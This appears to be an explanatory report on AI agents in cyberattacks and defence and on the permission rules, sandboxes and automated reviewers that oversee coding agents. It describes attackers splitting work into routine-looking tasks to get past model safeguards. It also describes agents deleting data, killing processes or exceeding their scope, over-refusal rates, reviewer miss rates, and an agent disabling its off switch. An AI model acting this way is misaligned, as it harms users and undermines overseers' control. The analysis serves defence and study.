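The FBI issued an alert in November 2026 about ARTEX, a freely available agent system that attackers had been using since at least August. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the system let people with little technical skill run several operations at once.

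### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders use agents for much of the same work. To protect a program, they have to find its flaws, and the most convincing proof that a flaw matters is often a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), which an attacker would also want. The inquiry into GTG-1002 was dual-use in this sense too, since Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data the inquiry produced.

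In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, reports that the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier.

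Partners' own counts are hard to check from outside, but Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and had outside firms review a sample of the findings. The model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but they confirmed the high or critical rating for only 1,094. More than a third of the sample was therefore either false or less serious than the model had claimed, though this is still a far better record than maintainers are used to from AI-generated bug reports.

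Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By late May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But it also says several maintainers were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

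Human work therefore limits defenders more than attackers. GTG-1002's operators could review hours of agent work in minutes because a wrong guess usually led only to a failed attempt. A defender has to reproduce the flaw, check whether a fix already exists, and write a report that a stranger can act on. The maintainer then has to change the program without breaking it for its users, who still have to install the update. Demirer and colleagues found the same bottleneck in ordinary programming.

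Organisations that control their own code can patch it faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to these companies fixing their own programs, which meant they did not have to wait for volunteers.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security research. It found 81 flaws in Firefox that earlier AI searches had missed. Mozilla rated all 81 as high severity and has released fixes for many of them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also used the model to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Business Today's *An AI model that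 can hack?* reports that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each working exploit, excluding the cost of fixes, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch for the total. Reports differ on how much has been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says that the owners have patched everything, while ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) says that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and that work on other fixes continued.

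These results do not show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Mozilla's experience suggests that a well-staffed team can remove hundreds of flaws before anyone exploits them, but attackers need only one remaining flaw. Help Net Security reports that Google's analysts counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws with no available patch) in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. The analysts do not say how many involved AI.

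### Telling an attacker from a defender

A provider can rarely identify an attack from one request. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the campaign into tasks that each looked routine. A real security tester might have made the same claims truthfully and asked for the same things, but would have had the system owner's permission.

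Account-level detection looks for patterns across many requests. Anthropic says that GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and that its investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as they identified them. By then the attackers had broken into some of their targets. This kind of detection shortens a campaign more than it prevents one, although investigators can also warn victims.

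If a provider acted sooner, on weaker evidence, it would shut out more honest users. Suppose 100,000 accounts do security work and 100 of them belong to attackers. A monitor that flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and 999 defenders. Automatic bans would remove about eleven defenders for each attacker. The provider can have people investigate the flagged accounts first, but the attackers' agents may keep working in the meantime.

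Attackers can also hide behind someone else's account. Software uses an API key, a string of characters, to access a model and bill the use to a customer, so requests made with a stolen key look like that customer's. The activist in the September report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Victims may first notice the theft on their bill, and Help Net Security reports cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day.

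Identity checks are meant to establish whether a user is authorised before the work begins. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced automated identity verification for people who wanted fewer refusals on security tasks, and it later added tiers with more permissive models. By late November its Daybreak programme had two levels above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue is for work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red covers advanced testing and is open only to approved organisations.

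OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation and intended work. Those it approves may not share their access with customers, or test any system without its owner's permission. The reduced refusals stay off until someone enables them. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval beyond Daybreak Red, and OpenAI restricts the network addresses from which organisations can reach it, which makes a stolen key less useful.

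Anthropic has staged access in a similar way. It first limited Mythos Preview to the original partners. In June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations that meet its security requirements. A separate verification programme lets security professionals use Anthropic's other models without some of the usual safeguards.

There is modest evidence that these restrictions work. Anthropic found no malicious use of its Mythos models or of Fable, another of its most capable lines, in the cyber operations it disrupted up to August 2026. One criminal actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. However, fewer people can use a restricted model, so fewer cases of misuse would turn up anyway. The same actor also stole working keys from an AI vendor and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days,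 which suggests that organisations with special access will become targets.

Checking the customer does not guarantee that the agent will stay within the customer's authority. OpenAI tested its models by offering them a service outside their permitted scope. According to ETV Bharat, GPT-5.6 Cyber left the service alone 94.49% of the time without special instructions, and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, did so 99.93% of the time. The older model overstepped about once in 18 attempts and the newer one about once in 1,400. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it on its own test, and an agent making thousands of attempts would still overstep occasionally.

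Restrictions on security work also cause models to refuse legitimate defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) compares how three versions of OpenAI's technology handled requests for advanced security work in August. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of them, the version for Daybreak Blue customers 2%, and the standard model 1.5%. Defenders who had passed the checks for Daybreak Blue therefore gained almost nothing on these tasks. In a later test of attacks on remote systems, GPT-6 Astra refused every task with Daybreak Blue enabled, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

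Both tests concentrate on the most dangerous work, so a defender who mostly reviews code would meet fewer refusals. The burden falls hardest on independent researchers, who cannot apply for Daybreak Red as individuals. Small organisations may also struggle to meet the security conditions. To reduce the cost, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services.

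Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The FBI's alert on ARTEX partly supports this complaint. Chinese models were the most common in the attacker-controlled systems the alert covers, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable, cheap and showed no visible safeguards when an attacker presented the work as security testing. American providers can't stop this use by banning accounts when someone else runs the model.

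Restricting the strongest models still makes sense if they find flaws that freely available ones miss, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox. But Anthropic expects models with skills like Mythos Preview's to become widely available soon. Staged access therefore gives defenders a head start of uncertain length, which helps only as far as maintainers can patch the flaws and users install the updates in time.

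## Limits set before anyone is asked: permissions, isolation and undoing

Before an agent asks its user for approval, the company running it decides how many requests she will get and how much damage a wrong answer can do. It does this by choosing which passwords the agent holds, which commands the harness accepts, which parts of the machine the agent can reach and where the backups are. An administrator who approves deletions on a server can recover from an occasional mistake if there is a good backup, but otherwise she has to get every approval right.

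### One deletion on its way to the disk

If the agent from the disk job tries to delete "backup_old" from an account that can read the folder but not change it, the operating system blocks the deletion and no other safeguard is needed. Giving a program only the access its task requires is what security engineers call least privilege. Applying this principle depends partly on suppliers. Railway, for example, gave Crane no way to limit his token's permissions.

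If the account can delete the folder, the harness checks the request against its permission rules. An allow rule lets a matching action run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule holds it until the user answers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode applies these rules first. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with few exceptions, and sends nearly everything else to the automated reviewer, including a shell command that deletes a folder.

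A sandbox limits what a command can touch once it runs. The operating system enforces the limit, so it holds however the model phrased the command. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default, and on a user's own machine its sandbox typically confines it to the current workspace. Codex needs approval only to go beyond that boundary, so if the administrator makes the whole data disk the workspace, the agent can delete "backup_old" without review.

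If the reviewer blocks the deletion, the model receives a reason and can try something else. The harness should record each request, whether or not it executed the action. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends logging who made each decision, when and why. By default, Claude Code's reviewer blocks the agent from writing to its own session transcripts, which helps keep them usable as evidence. The company can also use the log to see which limit to tighten.

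### Instructions and gates

An instruction in the prompt and a rule in the harness can have the same wording and still work differently. The instruction changes the odds that the model will propose an action, while the rule determines whether the harness carries it out. Let q be the chance that the model proposes a particular harmful action during a run, and g the chance that the harness executes it once proposed. The chance of harm is then

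q × g.

The instruction "Never delete the originals" lowers q. A deny rule that matches the command reduces g to zero, whatever q is. Lemkin's demand to see changes first and Crane's project rules affected only q.

Instructions can lower q a great deal. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, summarises "Overeager Coding Agents", a study of about 7,500 runs of four coding agents. Removing one sentence that required the user's consent raised the share of Claude Code runs that went beyond the request from 0% to 17.1%. OpenHands, an agent built to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7% for the other three. Asking can't explain all of that gap, because changing only the underlying model within one product moved the rate by as much as 15.9 percentage points.

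An instruction can also be lost in a long session, because harnesses condense earlier parts of the conversation to make room for new text. If a user tells Claude Code not to push her code to the shared repository, the reviewer in auto mode treats that as a reason to block a push. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so it no longer has her instruction if the condensed version omits it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

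Permission rules usually compare text, so a rule for one command may not match the same operation written another way. Anthropic suggests a small program that inspects the full command as a more reliable checkpoint. Withholding a credential is more reliable still, provided the agent can't find another one on the machine.

### One rule that empties the others

A user who is tired of approving small scripts may add a rule that allows any command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so a Python program can delete folders, send files over the network or start other programs.

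Suppose the administrator also has a deny rule for "rm", the usual command for deleting files, and an ask rule for uploads. Both rules still apply to commands that begin with the words they name. But the command to run a Python script begins with "python", so it matches the allow rule and runs, even if the script deletes the same files. This can happen without anyone intending it, because agents often write scripts for convenience when a job has many steps, as Craig's agent did when it wrote its own cleanup routine.

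In Codex, a rule like this lets commands run outside the sandbox, the only limit that would also have applied to Python. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had such rules. OpenAI advises allowing specific commands instead, such as the one that runs a project's tests.

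Claude Code suspends broad rules when a session enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. Narrow rules stay in force, although Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive option through. An optional setting sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer, adding a short wait each time.

### Making mistakes recoverable

Suppose that, besides the disk job, the administrator asks the agent to email customers about a short outage and to buy more storage if it still needs space. Deletions, emails and payments are all hard to reverse, but each can be made recoverable, or at least limited, in advance.

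| Measure | What happens on the server | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The agent lists what it would delete but deletes nothing; the administrator spots customer records on the list | She skims the list |
| Staging copy | The agent deletes the folder from a copy of the server; she discards the copy and makes another | The copy contains links to live files |
| Backup out of reach | The agent deletes the live folder; she restores it from a system the agent has no password for | The backup is old, or nobody has tested it |
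| Delayed sending | An email with the wrong date waits in an outbox for 30 minutes; she cancels it | Nobody looks in time |
| Spending cap | The agent orders the wrong storage; the payment card stops at $200 | The cap applies to each purchase and not to the total |

A dry run allows a decision to be made before there is anything to undo. A spending cap doesn't recover money, but it limits how much can be lost. The wording of the cap matters, because an agent limited to $50 per purchase can still spend $5,000 in 100 purchases.

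The hard part of the other measures is separation, since Craig's test copy and Crane's staging environment both left the agent a way to reach live data. A nightly backup under a different account would have limited Crane's loss to a day's changes. Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion becomes final works like the outbox, and both depend on somebody noticing in time.

These measures reduce the loss from an accident (L in the earlier inequality), which changes which approvals are worth asking for. If a backup can restore the disk in two hours, asking for approval of the two deletion requests in the server update is worthwhile only when the risk of an accident is at least 1 in 40, rather than 1 in 10,000 without the backup.

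AWS bases its guidance on this kind of trade-off. An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone and medium-risk actions while notifying an operator, but it needs explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. Software enforces these rules before an action runs. AWS sells the tools it recommends for this and gives no measurements of how well the scheme works, but the logic is sound. If a company makes an action reversible, it can often let the agent take it without approval, which leaves the approver more attention for the actions that still need review.

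AWS also warns against approvals with no time limit, which can leave an agent stalled while the approver is away. In Claude Code's auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown if the agent tries to remove a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. If nobody answers, the harness refuses the command and the agent continues without it. The check covers only two deletion commands and can miss some uses of them, so Anthropic says it doesn't replace a sandbox.

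### Reviewers that take the user's place

Anthropic released its automated reviewer in March 2026 as part of auto mode, and OpenAI followed in April with one for Codex called Auto-review.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic leaves these out because a persuasive explanation could make a dangerous action look safe, and command output can contain planted instructions. Including them also made the reviewer worse at spotting actions that exceeded the user's request.

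The reviewer has less information as a result. If the agent listed the contents of "backup_old" and found customer records there, the reviewer would not see the list and would have to decide based on only the administrator's request and the deletion command. The reviewer's default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so it would probably stop this deletion anyway.

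Codex gives its reviewer more information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a shortened transcript that includes the agent's visible updates and relevant command output, and it can run its own read-only checks. The reviewer could look inside the folder before deciding, but it is also exposed to any hostile text in the output.

Claude Code's default rules block many actions, including downloading and running code, deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk and granting access permissions. A user can lift most of these blocks, but only by naming the specific action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites shared history, and even "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user names the branch. A few blocks cannot be lifted. For example, the reviewer never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user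 who wants that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Codex's reviewer blocks similar actions, such as searching for passwords or weakening security broadly.

Companies can change which actions need human approval. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from merging code that no human has approved. With Claude Ship, a service described in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, a team can write a policy that lets Claude approve routine changes and sends riskier ones to people. Anthropic advises most customers to run it in observe-only mode first.

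### What the reviewers catch and miss

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. Two of them, the grant of full administrative control and the attempt to publish an internal report, were described earlier. In the third, Claude tried during a long session to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs using hundreds of graphics processors. Anthropic chose these successes itself, so they show what kind of accident a reviewer can prevent but not how often it does.

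In March 2026 Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped during employees' sessions. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees.

Anthropic chose that balance between missing dangerous actions and blocking harmless ones. The reviewer first applies a quick filter, which on its own missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second check then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. This cut false blocks about twentyfold but also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. A company with fragile systems might prefer the stricter setting and accept more interruptions.

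In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated a general request, or approval of a similar earlier action, as the user's permission for the action at hand. Anthropic says it has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The company has since changed the model behind the reviewer, so the March figures may not describe the current version. In a later Anthropic study, the reviewer blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did.

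The layers can save a person hours of review. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use that Trębacz and colleagues call illustrative, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer considered the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At 20 seconds per decision, a person would have spent four hours on the 720 requests, compared with one minute on the three.

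The reviewer also approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that users had approved. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the reviewer rarely blocks legitimate requests, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't, and some of the refusals may have been correct. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of agents overstepping. That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83% on real cases, since invented cases may be easier to recognise.

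Each company measured its own product, largely on its own employees' work, and each has an interest in selling agents that run for hours without stopping. Both also publish unflattering numbers, which makes the results more credible, but outside measurements on ordinary customers' work would be stronger evidence. In adversarial tests, both reviewers stopped most but not all attacks. Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee, and OpenAI adds that Auto-review can't protect against a model that hides its intentions or does harm inside the sandbox.

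### When the reviewer hands back to a person

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user, and auto mode resumes if she approves the action. Random errors alone could trigger the 20-block limit in a long session. At a false block rate of 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 harmless calls. Three random false blocks in a row would occur only about once in 16 million sets of three calls, so a run of three nearly always has a cause other than chance. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems, which an administrator can supply by listing the ones it should trust.

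The other possible cause is an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time, before the harness prompted a person. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that blocks one attempt will tend to block similar ones, and because Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Even so, the limit of three is more useful for signalling that something is wrong than for stopping a harmful agent.

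Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

An unattended run may have nobody available to take over. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached either limit. According to its current documentation, Claude Code refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue. This suits an overnight job with one problematic step, but it also means that reaching a limit no longer stops a persistently misguided agent.

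Many more people now rely on these reviewers without having chosen them. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that auto mode became Claude Code's default on 14 August for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November it was the default on every plan for sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

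On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on those three plans. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the apps do not mention the change in any entry up to 6 November, so the rollout remains unconfirmed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the mode, recommended using it in isolated environments. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which they can do without leaving auto mode. If the administrator adds an ask rule for the command that publishes changes to her website, Claude Code will prompt her whenever a command matches the rule, whatever the reviewer would have decided.

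## When an agent should stop and ask

An ask rule, such as one for commands that publish a website, takes a person's time whenever a command matches it. The rule is worth having if the person's answers prevent enough damage to justify that time.

### When a checkpoint pays for itself

Take a single action that has a chance p of being harmful and would then cause a loss L. If the harness runs it without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If a person reviews the action first, the company pays c for the review. The person blocks a harmful action with probability d, the catch rate, which prevents p × d × L of losses on average. She also blocks a harmless action with probability f, the false block rate, and each wrong refusal gives up a benefit B. The checkpoint pays when

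p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.

The inequality for the server update compared hours of waiting with hours of damage over a whole run and left out wrong refusals. This inequality covers a single action and is measured in money, and c now stands for the cost of review.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 1 in 10,000 of its actions is harmful, and a harmful action costs $20,000. The expected loss is $400 a day. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour and spends 20 seconds on each action costs about $67 a day. These numbers are invented, but an experiment on approving single actions, which the next section discusses, found a catch rate of 13.6%. At that rate, the reviewer would prevent about $54 of losses a day, assuming she never refuses a harmless action. To cover her cost, she would have to catch at least one in six harmful actions.

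Risk is rarely spread so evenly. Suppose four of the 200 actions carry 90% of the risk because they delete data or move money. Each of the four has an expected loss of $90. The reviewer could spend two minutes on each, at a cost of $2, and ignore the rest.

| What the reviewer checks | Catch rate | Losses prevented per day | Cost per day | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | $0 | $0 | $400 |
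| All 200 actions | 13.6% | $54 | $67 | $346 |
| The riskiest four | 50% | $180 | $8 | $220 |
| The riskiest four | 13.6% | $49 | $8 | $351 |
| Four chosen at random | 50% | $4 | $8 | $396 |

The 50% catch rate is an assumption. People may look harder at four requests than at 200, but even if they don't, checking the riskiest four saves $49 and costs $8. Choosing the right four matters much more than the catch rate. Four random actions carry only 2% of the risk on average, so checking them costs twice what it saves.

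Each of the other 196 actions has an expected loss of about $0.20, less than the $0.33 it costs to review one, so reviewing them would lose money even if the reviewer caught everything.

Selective review still leaves $220 of the original $400. Of this, $180 comes from harmful actions that the reviewer approves, and $40 from actions she never sees.

An automated reviewer also reduces what a person can add. If one blocked 83% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in its March test, the expected loss would fall from $400 to $68 a day. A person who then checked every action and caught 13.6% of the remaining harmful ones would prevent about $9 of losses at a cost of $67. She might prevent less, since the harmful actions the software missed may also be the hardest for her to recognise.

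### What review costs in practice

Review can cost more than running the model. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that oversight made up 70 to 75% of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* is less specific, giving that range for "an agent performing a customer service task in banking". It puts tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, at 20 to 25%. It names no bank and describes no sample, so the oversight figure is a consultancy's estimate for a type of work, not a measurement of one agent. The figure also excludes fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

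If the estimate is about right, halving the amount of review would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by just over a tenth. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases need human review.

An agent can save money even when human review is expensive. McKinsey expects specialists to review 10 to 20% of runs when agents open bank accounts. In its illustrative example, the total cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

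Pan argues that banks should find out where a checkpoint catches material problems and where it only adds delay. He also thinks a bank may need to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. The inequality would not include that benefit unless the bank assigned it a value.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A company can set rules in advance for when an agent should ask, but an agent may also become unsure in the middle of a task what its user wants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analysed whether to act, ask or do nothing in the case of LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help with a message. It then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility (the average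 value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

The same method works for the folder "backup_old". Let r be the probability that the administrator wants it deleted, and score each outcome from 0 to 1. Deletion scores 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't. Leaving the folder alone scores 1 if she wants to keep it, and 0.7 if she wants it gone, because the disk stays full. Asking leads to the right result either way but takes some of her time, so it scores 0.95. The expected utilities are

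- delete: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r
- leave alone: r × 0.7 + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 − 0.3r
- ask: 0.95.

The agent should leave the folder alone if r is below about 17%, ask if r is between that and 95%, and delete the folder if r is above 95%. If it can't ask, it should delete the folder only if r is above 77%.

| Situation | Leave alone | Ask | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, administrator at her desk | Below 17% | 17–95% | Above 95% |
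| Tested backup, so a wrong deletion scores 0.8 | Below 17% | 17–75% | Above 75% |
| No backup, administrator in a meeting, so asking scores 0.8 | Below 67% | 67–80% | Above 80% |

The third row shows a weakness of the method. When asking becomes more of a burden on the user, the agent should ask less often, and in some of the cases it no longer asks about, it will delete files instead. If the scores understate how bad a wrong deletion is, a busy user will lose files.

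Horvitz let users set the scores or the two thresholds. He also found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help, so LookOut could delay its offer. But he did not report testing whether the thresholds left users better off. LookOut also had an easier task than a modern agent. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 emails to answer one narrow question, and a wrong guess opened an unwanted calendar.

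A user may now have several agents that need answers at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) give the example of two coding agents, one that needs to know which time zone defines a business day and another that needs to know whether a customer can combine two discounts. In their model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it in existing records, ask, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. Each option has drawbacks, because searching uses computing power, a notification interrupts the person, an answer takes their time, and any wait holds up the task.

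Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the answer may not be in the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the chance that the next search succeeds falls to 21%, 14% and 8%. At some point, asking takes less effort than continuing to search.

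When an agent should stop and ask depends on more than how unsure it is. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person may answer while the agent works. If the agent finds the information first, it can withdraw the question. They also prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is optimal, because answering one question delays the others.

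One proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the best possible result. Its cost was also 18 to 31% lower on average than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the chances of finding each piece of information are known. It therefore applies better to questions about time zones than to dangerous commands, which a person may wrongly approve.

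### When a person's answer is worth waiting for

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when an agent gains by letting a person overrule it. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

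Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the expected value of waiting and that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ, the robot's incentive to let the human decide, is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it benefits her. Δ is positive if the robot is also uncertain whether the action would help or harm her, because her decision then gives the robot information it lacks.

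Suppose deleting the folder "backup_old" would save the administrator $100 with probability 99.9% and cost her $20,000 with probability 0.1%. Deleting it immediately is worth $99.90 − $20 = $79.90 on average. Asking first is worth $99.90 if she always decides correctly, so the agent gains $20 by asking. If the agent were certain that the folder was junk, it would expect to gain nothing by asking.

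The gain also disappears if her answer is unrelated to whether the deletion is harmful. If she refuses 10% of requests at random, waiting is worth 0.9 × $79.90, or about $72, which is less than acting at once. If she approves everything, waiting has the same value as acting, minus the cost of asking.

This reasoning leads back to the inequality for a worthwhile checkpoint. If the agent would otherwise act, asking a person with catch rate d and false block rate f changes the expected result by

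p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × B − c.

A perfectly rational human has d = 1 and f = 0, and the original game sets c to zero. A human who refuses at random has d = f, so asking them lowers the expected result whenever the action was worth taking on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a human who sometimes errs. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

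Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows and as the human's choices follow U more closely. It becomes less attractive if the robot strongly favours one option and the human often overrules it. In some cases the robot is right not to wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

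The danger is that an agent will wrongly judge its user too irrational to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so designers can't simply make an agent doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who signals her preferences to a robot that learns from them. When her rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it remains uncertain.

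These results depend on strong assumptions. The original game has a single decision, asking carries no penalty, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The robot must also aim at the human's good. Language models don't work by maximising an explicit estimate of their user's utility, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular coding agent will ask. This is a reason to put checkpoints in the harness, where they apply whether or not the agent would choose to wait.

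### Triggers and the confident agent that is wrong

A harness can't calculate p and L for every action, so companies use triggers, which are simpler signs that an action deserves review. Guidance from the research firm Gartner, published in a Japanese version by ITmedia (2026), lists five triggers: uncertainty, sensitive topics, actions outside the agent's authority, large business impact and random selection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds novelty, so that an action the agent has not taken before in that context gets more scrutiny than a routine one.

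| Trigger | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Deleting files, sending email, buying something | Someone has to classify actions in advance and may classify one wrongly |
| Money or data threshold | A payment over $500, an export of over 1,000 records | Many small actions stay under the limit; a single leaked password does too |
| Outside the mandate | A system or topic that is not on the agent's list | The mandate is vague, or the list is broader than the task |
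| Low confidence | The agent's confidence score falls below a set level | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Random sampling | 2% of finished actions | Most harmful actions are not in the sample, and the others have already happened |

Irreversibility is the most common trigger and a sensible default, but it only roughly tracks risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends approval for every irreversible action and generally none for reading files or searching the web. But a search query can leak a company secret, and some irreversible actions aren't worth checking. If a misdirected email would cost $50 and 1 in 10,000 goes astray, the expected loss is half a cent per email, far below the $0.33 it costs to check one.

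Asking when confidence is low requires no list of dangerous actions, but it can miss mistakes that an agent makes with high confidence. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, calls for a request when the probability of the agent's next planned action falls below a threshold. This probability measures how strongly the model favours the action, not whether the action is right. An agent that has mistaken a live folder for a copy may strongly favour deleting it. Crane's agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, and a confidence trigger would have helped only if the agent had registered that this was a guess.

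In the 200-action example, suppose the agent is confident about three of the four risky actions. A confidence trigger would then select only the fourth, and the losses prevented would fall from $180 a day to $45. If the agent were confident about all four, it would not ask about any of them.

*A2H* also requires approval for irreversible actions, regardless of the agent's confidence, and alerts a person when an agent gets stuck in a loop or exceeds a set number of steps. The step limit would not have helped Crane, whose database disappeared after a single request. Gartner also advises companies to send some subjects, including customer complaints, legal matters and regulated advice, to a person however confident the agent appears.

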